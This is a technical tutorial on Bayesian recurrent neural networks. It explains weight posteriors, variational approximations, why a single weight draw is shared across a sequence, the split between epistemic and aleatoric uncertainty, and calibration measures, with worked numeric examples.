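# Bayesian recurrent neural networks: weight distributions, their approximations and the uncertainty they give

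## What a distribution over network weights represents

A Bayesian recurrent neural network is a neural network for sequences whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, and ordinary training searches for one good setting of them. Usually, though, many settings fit the training sequences about equally well but give different outputs for a new sequence. A distribution over weights includes all of these settings, each with a probability in proportion to its plausibility, so disagreement among their outputs indicates what the training data did not determine.

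The idea dates from the early 1990s, when it was applied to networks without recurrence. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a Gaussian approximation to the weight distribution to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave every weight a mean and a variance and trained both, mainly to limit how much information the weights could hold. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, sampled complete sets of weights by simulating a dynamical system. Later work on recurrent networks uses all three approaches.

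### Feedforward and recurrent networks

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to every entry. A recurrent network applies the same layer again and again along a sequence. At step $t$ it combines the current input $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector carried over from the previous step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the simplest version as

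$$h_t = \phi(x_t W_h + h_{t-1} U_h + b_h),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A further matrix turns the hidden state into a prediction. For next-word prediction, Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, compute $\mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$ at every step: the softmax exponentiates the scores in $V h_t$ and divides by their total, which yields one probability for each word in the vocabulary. To classify a sentence they apply it once, to the final hidden state.

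Plain recurrent networks have trouble learning from events many steps back. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell $c_t$ and gates that control it. Leaving out the biases, as Gal and Ghahramani do, its equations are

$$i_t = \mathrm{sigm}(x_t W_i + h_{t-1} U_i), \qquad f_t = \mathrm{sigm}(x_t W_f + h_{t-1} U_f),$$
$$o_t = \mathrm{sigm}(x_t W_o + h_{t-1} U_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(x_t W_g + h_{t-1} U_g),$$
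$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

The function sigm maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. So the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell goes into the hidden state. With $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell barely changes in a step, which is how an LSTM can retain information for a long time. These equations contain eight weight matrices, and a Bayesian LSTM puts a distribution over all of them.

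Training uses backpropagation through time, which *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) describes as unrolling $T$ steps of recurrence into a feedforward network with $T$ layers that share the same weights. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of the error with respect to each weight. Because each weight is used at every step, its gradient is the sum of $T$ contributions. This takes too much computation for long sequences, so practitioners split them into pieces, start each piece from the last hidden state of the previous one, and don't pass gradients between pieces.

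In 2017, Fortunato and colleagues described recurrent networks as the state of the art on a wide range of sequence tasks. Transformers, which compare positions in a text directly instead of carrying a recurrent hidden state from word to word, have since replaced them in most language work. Language results from those years are still useful for comparing ways to train an LSTM, but they don't show how well current models predict text.

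### From likelihood to posterior

A network with weights $w$ assigns some probability to the outputs in the training data $D$. That probability, seen as a function of $w$, is the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$. Its negative logarithm, the negative log-likelihood or NLL, is the usual training loss. For a text of $T$ words it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_{1:t}, w), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp(\mathrm{NLL}/T).$$

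A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 words at every step would have a perplexity of 100. For a sense of scale, Fortunato and colleagues list a perplexity of 82.1 for a well-regularised LSTM on the test text of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, which works out at 4.41 nats (natural-logarithm units) of NLL per word. When the output is a number and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the NLL of one observation is, up to a constant,

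$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, let the network output $\sigma^2$ as well as $f(x)$. A large predicted variance reduces the weight of the error on a noisy input, while the $\log \sigma^2$ term in the loss penalizes predicting high variance for every input.

Minimising the NLL gives a single setting of the weights. The Bayesian alternative begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights fixed before the data come in, and applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior:

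$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The usual prior is a standard Gaussian on every weight. Researchers use it more for convenience than because they believe it, since nobody has a view on what one entry in a forget-gate matrix should be. Neal named choosing a meaningful prior as one of the two difficulties of Bayesian neural networks, the other being the integral over the weights. He responded by working out which functions a prior on weights implies. As the network grows, some priors on weights converge to a sensible limit, such as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

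To predict, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_s).$$

Each $w_s$ is a weight draw, one complete setting of the network's weights sampled from the posterior. A recurrent network uses the same draw at every step of the sequence. The average is over the $S$ networks' predictions, not their weights. Standard training in effect replaces the integral with a point estimate of the weights, which Gan and colleagues warn may give over-confident predictions on new text.

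### One weight, solved exactly

All of this can be done by hand for a series in which each value is a multiple of the last plus noise:

$$y_t = w\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,1), \qquad w \sim N(0,1).$$

The logarithm of the posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood. Collecting the powers of $w$ gives

$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_t y_{t-1}^2\Big) w^2 + w \sum_t y_t\, y_{t-1} + \text{constant}.$$

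A quadratic with a negative leading term is the logarithm of a Gaussian, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Its precision (one over its variance) is $1 + \sum y_{t-1}^2$, where the 1 comes from the prior and the sum from the data. Its mean $m$ is $\sum y_t y_{t-1}$ divided by that precision. The standard deviation $s$ of $w$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, when the sum of squares is 9, and 0.10 when it is 99. Precision depends on the size of the past values as well as their number, so a single value of nearly 10 narrows the posterior as much as ninety-nine values of size 1.

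The forecast for the next value is also Gaussian, with mean $m\, y_T$ and variance $1 + s^2 y_T^2$. If the latest value is 3, the variance is 1.9 after the smaller amount of data and 1.09 after the larger, and no amount of data takes it below 1. If the latest value is 10, the variances are 11 and 2, because the forecast multiplies any error in $w$ by the latest value.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

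The term $s^2 y_T^2$ is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and shrinks with more data. The 1 is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes that would remain if $w$ were known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions. A person can do no better than even odds on whether a coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find the answer in a dictionary. Kendall and Gal express epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over a Bayesian network's weights and aleatoric uncertainty as a distribution over its outputs.

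In a language model, the same average probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If two weight draws both give a word probability 0.5, the word is a toss-up under either draw. If one draw gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the draws disagree, and more text could show which is right. A single trained network gives only one probability, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

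The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data have one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the supposedly irreducible uncertainty disappears. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, likewise says that measuring something new about each example can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although collecting more examples of the same sort does not. When a model forecasts electricity demand without temperature data, for example, much of the apparent noise may be due to weather.

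A second limitation, more important for what follows, is that the posterior covers only uncertainty about the weights of one chosen architecture. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count doubt about the choice of model class as epistemic, and a distribution over weights leaves that out. In the one-weight example, the posterior precision depends only on the past values $y_{t-1}$, not on how well $w\,y_{t-1}$ predicts the next value. If the series actually followed the value two steps back, the posterior would still narrow around the best weight for the wrong model, with a standard deviation of 0.10 when the sum reached 99.

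The literature also uses "epistemic" loosely. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the field's vocabulary with that of physics, the word usually means uncertainty in the parameters after training. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers have applied it to several distinct quantities, and that two labels are too few for everything they want to measure. It also argues that the spread of the weights need not correspond to any reducible uncertainty in the predictions. This mismatch is unavoidable in networks with hidden units.

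### Why the exact answer disappears

The one-weight posterior is Gaussian because the quantity that passes from step to step is itself observed. Hide it, and the algebra fails even without a nonlinear function. Take a hidden state $h_t = u\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ that starts at zero, feed in the inputs 1, 0, 0, and observe only the final state plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The states are $1$, $u$ and $u^2$. If the observation is 4 and the prior on $u$ is again $N(0,1)$, then

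$$\log p(u \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - u^2)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This curve has two peaks, at $u = 1.87$ and $u = -1.87$. The posterior mean is 0, where the density is about 450 times lower than at either peak, so averaging the weights would produce a poor network. Both peaks predict 3.5 on the training input, but on the new input 0, 1, 0, where the final state is $u$ itself, they predict 1.87 and −1.87. A method that finds only one peak will miss this disagreement away from the training data.

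Real networks add nonlinear functions, nested once per time step, and many weights. As Kendall and Gal note, the integral $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule then has no analytic solution, and neither does the predictive integral. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible. The network on which Fortunato and colleagues tested their method has two LSTM layers of 650 units. If the word vectors also have 650 entries, the eight matrices in each layer hold 3.38 million weights, so trying just two values for each weight in both layers would take $2^{6{,}760{,}000}$ evaluations.

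The number of peaks also grows. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a layer of 650 units has $650!$ equivalent arrangements of any one solution. These peaks greatly increase the spread of the weights without increasing the disagreement between predictions, which supports the complaint in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Other peaks represent different functions. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) see these as the main appeal of Bayesian averaging, because the posterior of a modern network can contain many complementary solutions to one problem.

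Practical methods therefore either draw approximate samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution $q(w)$ to it. Fitting needs a measure of mismatch, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw,$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With $q$ in front, the penalty is heavy where $q$ puts probability and $p$ has almost none, and light where $p$ has probability that $q$ misses. For the two-peaked posterior above, the best Gaussian sitting on a single peak has a divergence of about 0.7 nats, against about 2.9 for the best Gaussian centred between them, which wastes much of its probability on the empty middle. So the fit settles on one peak and reports a small uncertainty around it. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods,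 as methods of this fitting kind are called, typically underestimate posterior uncertainty, though they add that there are exceptions.

### Random weights and random hidden states

Another family of recurrent models also has random quantities inside it, and for a different purpose. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, start from the fact that the hidden state of a standard recurrent network follows deterministically from its inputs, which they think too rigid for data as variable as natural speech. They add a random variable $z_t$ at every step, borrowing from the variational autoencoder, a model that generates data from unobserved random variables and trains a second network to infer them. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) gives the resulting joint distribution as

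$$p(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_{\le t})\; p(z_t \mid x_{<t}, z_{<t}).$$

A Bayesian recurrent network assigns a sequence the probability

$$p(x_{1:T} \mid D) = \int p(w \mid D) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, w)\, dw.$$

The model of Chung and colleagues draws a new $z_t$ at each step of each sequence, inside the product. In the Bayesian network, $w$ is outside the product and is inferred from the whole training set. More recordings narrow the distribution of $w$ but don't reduce the differences between speakers, so a well-trained model of speech should keep its $z_t$ just as variable. The spread of $z_t$ therefore represents aleatoric uncertainty. A network can have random states and still have one fixed setting of its weights, in which case it doesn't represent any uncertainty about them.

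The term "variational RNN" refers to two different models. Chung and colleagues use it for a network that draws random states, while Gal and Ghahramani use it for a network with a distribution over its weights and no random states. Both models take the name from variational inference, the method used to train them. A single model can have both random states and a distribution over its weights.

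## Why one weight draw must serve a whole sequence

The integral over the weights $w$ is outside the product over time steps, so each weight draw must stay the same for the whole sequence. Drawing new weights at each step would describe a different model, in which the rules that generate the series change at random between steps.

### The likelihood and the penalty

Gal and Ghahramani derive the rule by writing the network out as a nested function. After three steps, the hidden state is

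$$h_3 = f_w(x_3,\, f_w(x_2,\, f_w(x_1, h_0))).$$

The same $w$ appears in all three places, so to estimate an average over $w$, one draws a single value and uses it in all three. Drawing a separate value for each place would estimate an average over three independent sets of weights, which the model doesn't have.

The penalty for departing from the prior follows from the same fact. For any distribution $q(w)$,

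$$\log p(D) = \log \int q(w)\, \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{q(w)}\, dw \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_{1:t}, w)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which variational training maximises. Its first term measures how well the weights fit the data, and its second is the penalty. As Fortunato and colleagues point out, the fit has $T$ terms but the penalty counts only once, however many steps the network runs for.

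Counting the penalty $T$ times would make the best $q$ proportional to $p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{1/T}$, as if the data carried only $1/T$ of their actual information. In the one-weight series of the previous section, ninety-nine past values of size 1 reduced the standard deviation of $w$ from 1 to 0.10. With the penalty counted ninety-nine times, it would fall only to 0.71.

Training can still use a different weight draw for each sequence, as Gal and Ghahramani do, because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses of the sequences. The same is true of the losses at each step, so training could also use a different draw for each step's loss. But the loss at step 20 depends on a hidden state computed over the nineteen earlier steps, so a new draw for step 20 would require running the sequence again from the start. With one draw, a single pass gives all $T$ loss terms.

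Using one weight draw for a whole sequence is simple to implement. The LSTM forecaster in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) samples its weights at the first step and reuses them for the rest of the sequence, and 150 such draws give the forecast and its spread. In dropout, which switches off random units, the equivalent is to drop the same units at every step. The BARNN model is a deliberate exception. According to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), it samples new weights at each step from a distribution that depends on past states.

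### Twenty steps with one uncertain weight

A network with a single weight and no noise shows how much is at stake. Let

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1, \qquad w \sim N(0.9,\, 0.05^2).$$

With one shared draw, the state after 20 steps is $w^{20}$. With a new draw at each step, it is the product $w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{20}$. The standard deviations are:

| Step | One shared draw | New draw at each step |
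|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

A weight of 0.95, one standard deviation above the mean, gives a final state of 0.36, while 0.85 gives 0.04. A shared draw repeats its error at every step, so the error compounds, whereas the errors of independent draws partly cancel. For small errors, the spread of $\log h_t$ grows in proportion to $t$ with a shared draw and to $\sqrt{t}$ with independent draws, so after 20 steps it is about 4.5 times larger with a shared draw. Converting $\log h_t$ back to $h_t$ stretches the high values, which raises this ratio to more than nine. It also shifts the mean, which is 0.21 with a shared draw and 0.12 with independent draws.

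The two procedures agree exactly at step 1. A test of one-step forecasts would therefore not reveal the mistake.

The mistake was common in work on control, where planners use a learned model to predict what a machine will do. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of systems such as

$$x_{k+1} = (0.95 + \theta)\,x_k + \text{noise},$$

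first with $\theta$ fixed for each trajectory and then with $\theta$ redrawn at every step. Redrawing made the spread much smaller. Many methods for Gaussian processes had in effect been doing this, by treating successive evaluations of one unknown function as independent. That turns ignorance about the system into noise within it. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, likewise found that earlier work had wrongly assumed independence between successive predicted states, and the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) still lists the assumption as implicit in recursive one-step prediction.

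Redrawing the weights at each step understates the uncertainty when repeated errors push the state in the same direction, but can overstate it when they alternate. Hewing and colleagues also consider an unknown offset, $x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + \text{noise}$. In the long run, a fixed $\theta$ shifts the state by $20\,\theta$, whereas redrawn offsets contribute a standard deviation only 3.2 times that of $\theta$. If 0.95 is replaced by −0.95, the state flips sign at each step. The effects of a fixed offset then largely cancel, shifting the state by only $0.51\,\theta$, while redrawn offsets still contribute a standard deviation 3.2 times that of $\theta$.

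### The compromise in truncated training

Training on long sequences breaks the one-draw rule. Fortunato and colleagues cut the text into pieces and take a new weight draw for every minibatch, the group of pieces that the network processes together. The hidden state carried over from the previous piece therefore comes from an earlier draw. They treat that state as a fixed input when computing the loss for a piece, although in the exact model it would change with $w$. They divide the penalty among the pieces so that it still counts once in total.

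In the 20-step example, a new draw after step 10 gives a final standard deviation of 0.14, about half the correct value. Rerunning all the earlier text under the new draw would remove the inconsistency, but each piece would take much longer to compute. The compromise is unnecessary at prediction time, because prediction needs no gradients and each draw can run through the whole text.

### Joint predictions

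A shared draw also links the predictions at different steps. Take again two equally likely draws, one of which gives the correct symbol probability 0.9 at each step and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 for each symbol, but the probability that the first two are both correct is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 = 0.41,$$

not $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Once the first symbol has turned out correct, the second has probability $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. The first symbol is evidence about the weights: it raises the probability of the better draw from 0.5 to 0.9, and $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

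With $S$ draws, the correct prediction at step $t$ is a weighted average,

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, D) \approx \sum_{s=1}^{S} \omega_s\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, w_s), \qquad \omega_s \propto \prod_{i<t} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, w_s),$$

so a draw that predicted the earlier symbols well counts for more. Averaging separately at each step keeps every $\omega_s$ at $1/S$. The earlier symbols still influence the prediction through each draw's hidden state, but the evidence about which draw to trust is lost.

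*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives how much log-likelihood is lost by predicting several future outcomes separately from the same observed past. If the model is correct, the expected loss is the sum of the mutual information between each of these outcomes and the ones before it, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the two symbols above, the loss is 0.22 nats.

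One example has two coins, each with probability 0.5 of heads on the next toss. Coin A is fair, but coin B always lands on the same side, and a single toss shows which. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss coin B first, because the result shows whether to keep using it.

Mittal and colleagues then tested the effect on decisions, using transformers and artificial data. In one task, a program chose repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards. It used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option and picks the higher. Noise averages out in multi-step forecasts, and drawing the values from these instead of one-step forecasts reduced the shortfall in reward relative to the best option by up to 60%. In another task, the program chose which examples to label, and it needed almost ten times fewer labels with multi-step forecasts than with one-step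 forecasts to reach the same accuracy.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark on artificial data, most Bayesian methods did not significantly outperform a single ordinary network when the test scored one prediction at a time, as standard tests do, but clear differences between methods appeared when it scored ten predictions jointly.

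In translation and speech recognition, however, Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that averaging probabilities at each word or word fragment worked slightly better throughout than averaging the probabilities of whole sequences. They averaged over transformers trained from different random starts, ten for each translation task and six for speech, and treated them like weight draws. In English–German translation, step-by-step averaging scored 30.1 against 29.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On the harder speech test, its word error rate was 11.3% against 12.6%.

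Malinin and Gales suggest that the search procedure is responsible, since it chooses its output one word at a time. A second reason is probably that one network can dominate the sequence average. If its log-probability is better than another's by 0.2 nats per word, the odds in its favour after fifty words are about 22,000 to 1, and the average is in effect that one network. This is the right result if one of the ten networks is exactly correct, but if all ten are wrong in different ways, it loses the benefit of combining them. The case for sequence-level averaging thus depends on having draws that represent the posterior well, and ten networks may be too few.

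### Weight draws in rollouts

A rollout is a forecast of several steps in which the model's own predictions become its next inputs. The shared-draw rule gives the following procedure:

1. Sample one set of weights and run the network over the observed history to obtain its hidden state.
2. Sample the next value from the network's prediction and feed it back as input.
3. Repeat to the end of the forecast with the same weights, but with new outcome noise at every step.
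4. Do the same for other weight draws, then average the trajectories or measure their spread at each step.

Strictly, if the history is new data, each draw should also count in proportion to the probability it gave that history, as in the two-symbol example.

Networks have a practical advantage over Gaussian processes here. The exact Gaussian process method that Hewing and colleagues describe takes computation that grows with the cube of the forecast length, because every sampled state adds a condition on the unknown function. A weight draw already specifies a complete function, so each further step takes one more pass through the network.

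Resampling states during a rollout can undo the benefit of a shared weight draw. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process model in PILCO, a control method, with a Bayesian neural network. They described repeated application of that network as a simple Bayesian recurrent network. Their algorithm samples weights once for each simulated trajectory and keeps them. After every step, however, it fits a Gaussian to the states of all the trajectories and draws new states from it, which separates each state from the weights that produced it. In the 20-step example, this would bring the standard deviation back down to 0.03. They found the Gaussian step crucial for learning to control the system, because it penalises actions after which the predicted states split into separate groups. Their method achieved a 25% lower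 cost than PILCO at swinging a pendulum upright on a cart, but the resampling makes that result weak evidence for shared draws.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches more directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five networks on resampled data and predicted 20 trajectories at a time, either choosing a network at random at each step or keeping one for the whole trajectory. Across four simulated control tasks, the method of propagating uncertainty made only a minor difference, much less than the choice of model. This may be because their controller chooses actions by average predicted reward and replans after every step, so the spread late in a forecast has little effect on its choices.

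Keeping the draw fixed has another use, which Chua and colleagues note: it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For any forecast quantity $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w)]}_{\text{within a draw}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w])}_{\text{between draws}}.$$

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. This calculation would be impossible if the weights changed at every step, because no trajectory would come from a single draw of the weights.

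Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to a global weather model in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*. They keep each of eight weight draws for 20 six-hour steps and run six trajectories per draw, randomly altering the atmospheric state at every step. The within-draw term measures uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, some of which better observations could remove, so it isn't purely aleatoric. Each draw's average is noisy because it comes from only six trajectories, and this noise adds about a sixth of the within-draw variance to the estimated between-draw variance. In a selected subset of tropical-cyclone forecasts, varying the weights generally produced the wider spread, but varying the atmospheric state gave more accurate storm tracks.

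## How calibration and epistemic uncertainty are measured

Researchers can check a model's calibration by comparing its probabilities with observed outcomes. They can test measures of epistemic uncertainty only indirectly, because they can't observe how much of a model's uncertainty should be epistemic. Measures of calibration therefore have firmer support.

### Class probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by the probability of the most likely class, then averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

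$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

A bin with 200 of 1,000 predictions, a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70 adds 0.03 to the total.

Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel, which makes the ECE too low. Chance variation makes it too high, since even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 0.024 between confidence and accuracy on 100 predictions made at 0.9 confidence. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) uses the adaptive calibration error, a variant whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so that none is nearly empty.

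The main weakness of the ECE is that an uninformative model can get a perfect score. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half. A forecaster who says 50% every day has an ECE of zero, and so does one who gives the correct probability each day. Their average NLLs differ, at 0.693 nats for the first forecaster and 0.325 nats for the second.

The NLL separates the two forecasters because it is a proper scoring rule. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, call a loss proper if reporting the true distribution $p$ minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report $q$ does as well. For the NLL,

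$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The weather itself contributes 0.325 nats per day, and the constant forecast adds 0.368. The Brier score, the squared distance between the class probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s, is also strictly proper. Neither score shows whether a bad result comes from poor calibration or from vague predictions, so the ECE is still useful beside them.

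### Continuous outcomes

For a numerical outcome $y_i$, let $F_i$ be the model's cumulative distribution function, averaged over weight draws, and $Q_i(\tau)$ its $\tau$-quantile. If the model is calibrated, a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls below $Q_i(\tau)$. The regression version of the ECE averages the departures over $K$ chosen levels:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{quantile}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_i \le Q_i(\tau_k)\} - \tau_k \Big|.$$

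Some papers square the differences or use central intervals instead of quantiles, so their figures are not comparable.

The probability integral transform, $u_i = F_i(y_i)$, shows what kind of error is present. Its values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the model is calibrated. A histogram with peaks at both ends means the predictive distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

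Many forecasting papers report only intervals. For lower and upper limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ (here $u_i$ is a limit, not the transform),

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}, \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - l_i).$$

Coverage is of little use without interval width, because a model could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise. The same problem arises in classification. Ulmer and colleagues form a prediction set by adding the most likely classes until their probabilities total 95%, and the sets from some of their LSTMs almost always include the correct class only because they are large. The interval score combines coverage and width in one proper score. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

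The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 dz = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent samples from $F$. The second form lets one compute it from simulated forecasts. It is a proper score in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error. It punishes a confident miss less than the NLL does. If an outcome is five standard deviations from a Gaussian forecast's mean, the NLL is 12.5 nats higher than at the mean, whereas the CRPS is about 4.4 standard deviations. A few extreme errors can therefore reverse a ranking by NLL and leave a ranking by CRPS almost unchanged.

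All these measures need the full predictive distribution, including observation noise. A common mistake is to treat the spread of the network's outputs across weight draws as a 90% interval for outcomes. In the one-weight series from the first section, with a latest value of 3, the noise variance was 1, and the variance due to the weight was 0.9 after the smaller amount of data and 0.09 after the larger. Intervals based on the weight alone would cover 74% of outcomes after the smaller amount and 36% after the larger. This coverage falls towards zero with more data because the intervals leave out the noise, not because of a fault in the weight distribution.

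### Forecasts over many steps

An hourly forecast for the next day usually comes with a separate 90% interval for each of the 24 hours. If misses were independent, all 24 values would fall inside their intervals only $0.9^{24} \approx 8\%$ of the time. Errors usually persist from one hour to the next, which raises this figure, up to a maximum of 90% if every path that misses one interval misses them all.

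A user deciding whether a battery will last the day, for example, needs intervals that cover the whole path, and these must be wider. Giving each hour a miss probability of $0.1/24$ guarantees at least 90% path coverage for any pattern of dependence, but makes Gaussian intervals 1.74 times as wide as 90% hourly intervals. A band widened just until it contains 90% of simulated paths can be narrower. This works only if the paths have realistic dependence between steps, which requires drawing the weights once per path.

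Persistent errors also make coverage harder to estimate. With 1,000 independent outcomes, the standard error of a 90% coverage figure is 0.9 percentage points. If the outcomes come in blocks of 24 that are covered or missed together, the effective sample size is only about 42, and the standard error rises to 4.6 points. A difference between 88% and 92% could then easily be due to chance.

Average coverage can hide large failures. Coverage averages 90% if it is 98% over the first 12 hours of a forecast and 82% over the last 12. It also averages 90% if it is 92% in ordinary conditions and 52% in a regime, such as a heatwave, that makes up a twentieth of the data. Reporting coverage separately by horizon and by regime reveals both failures, although a rare regime may offer too few independent cases for a precise figure.

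### Splitting total uncertainty

For a classifier with $S$ weight draws, each giving class probabilities $p_s$ and with average $\bar p$, the standard split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much knowing the right draw of the weights would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard in several applications, including detecting unfamiliar inputs.

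The variance split from the previous section has the same structure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies it to each class separately:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s(1-p_s) + \mathrm{Var}_s(p_s).$$

The two splits give these results for a yes-or-no outcome with two weight draws:

| | Draws predict 0.9 and 0.1 | Both draws predict 0.5 |
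|---|---|---|
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the draws | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |
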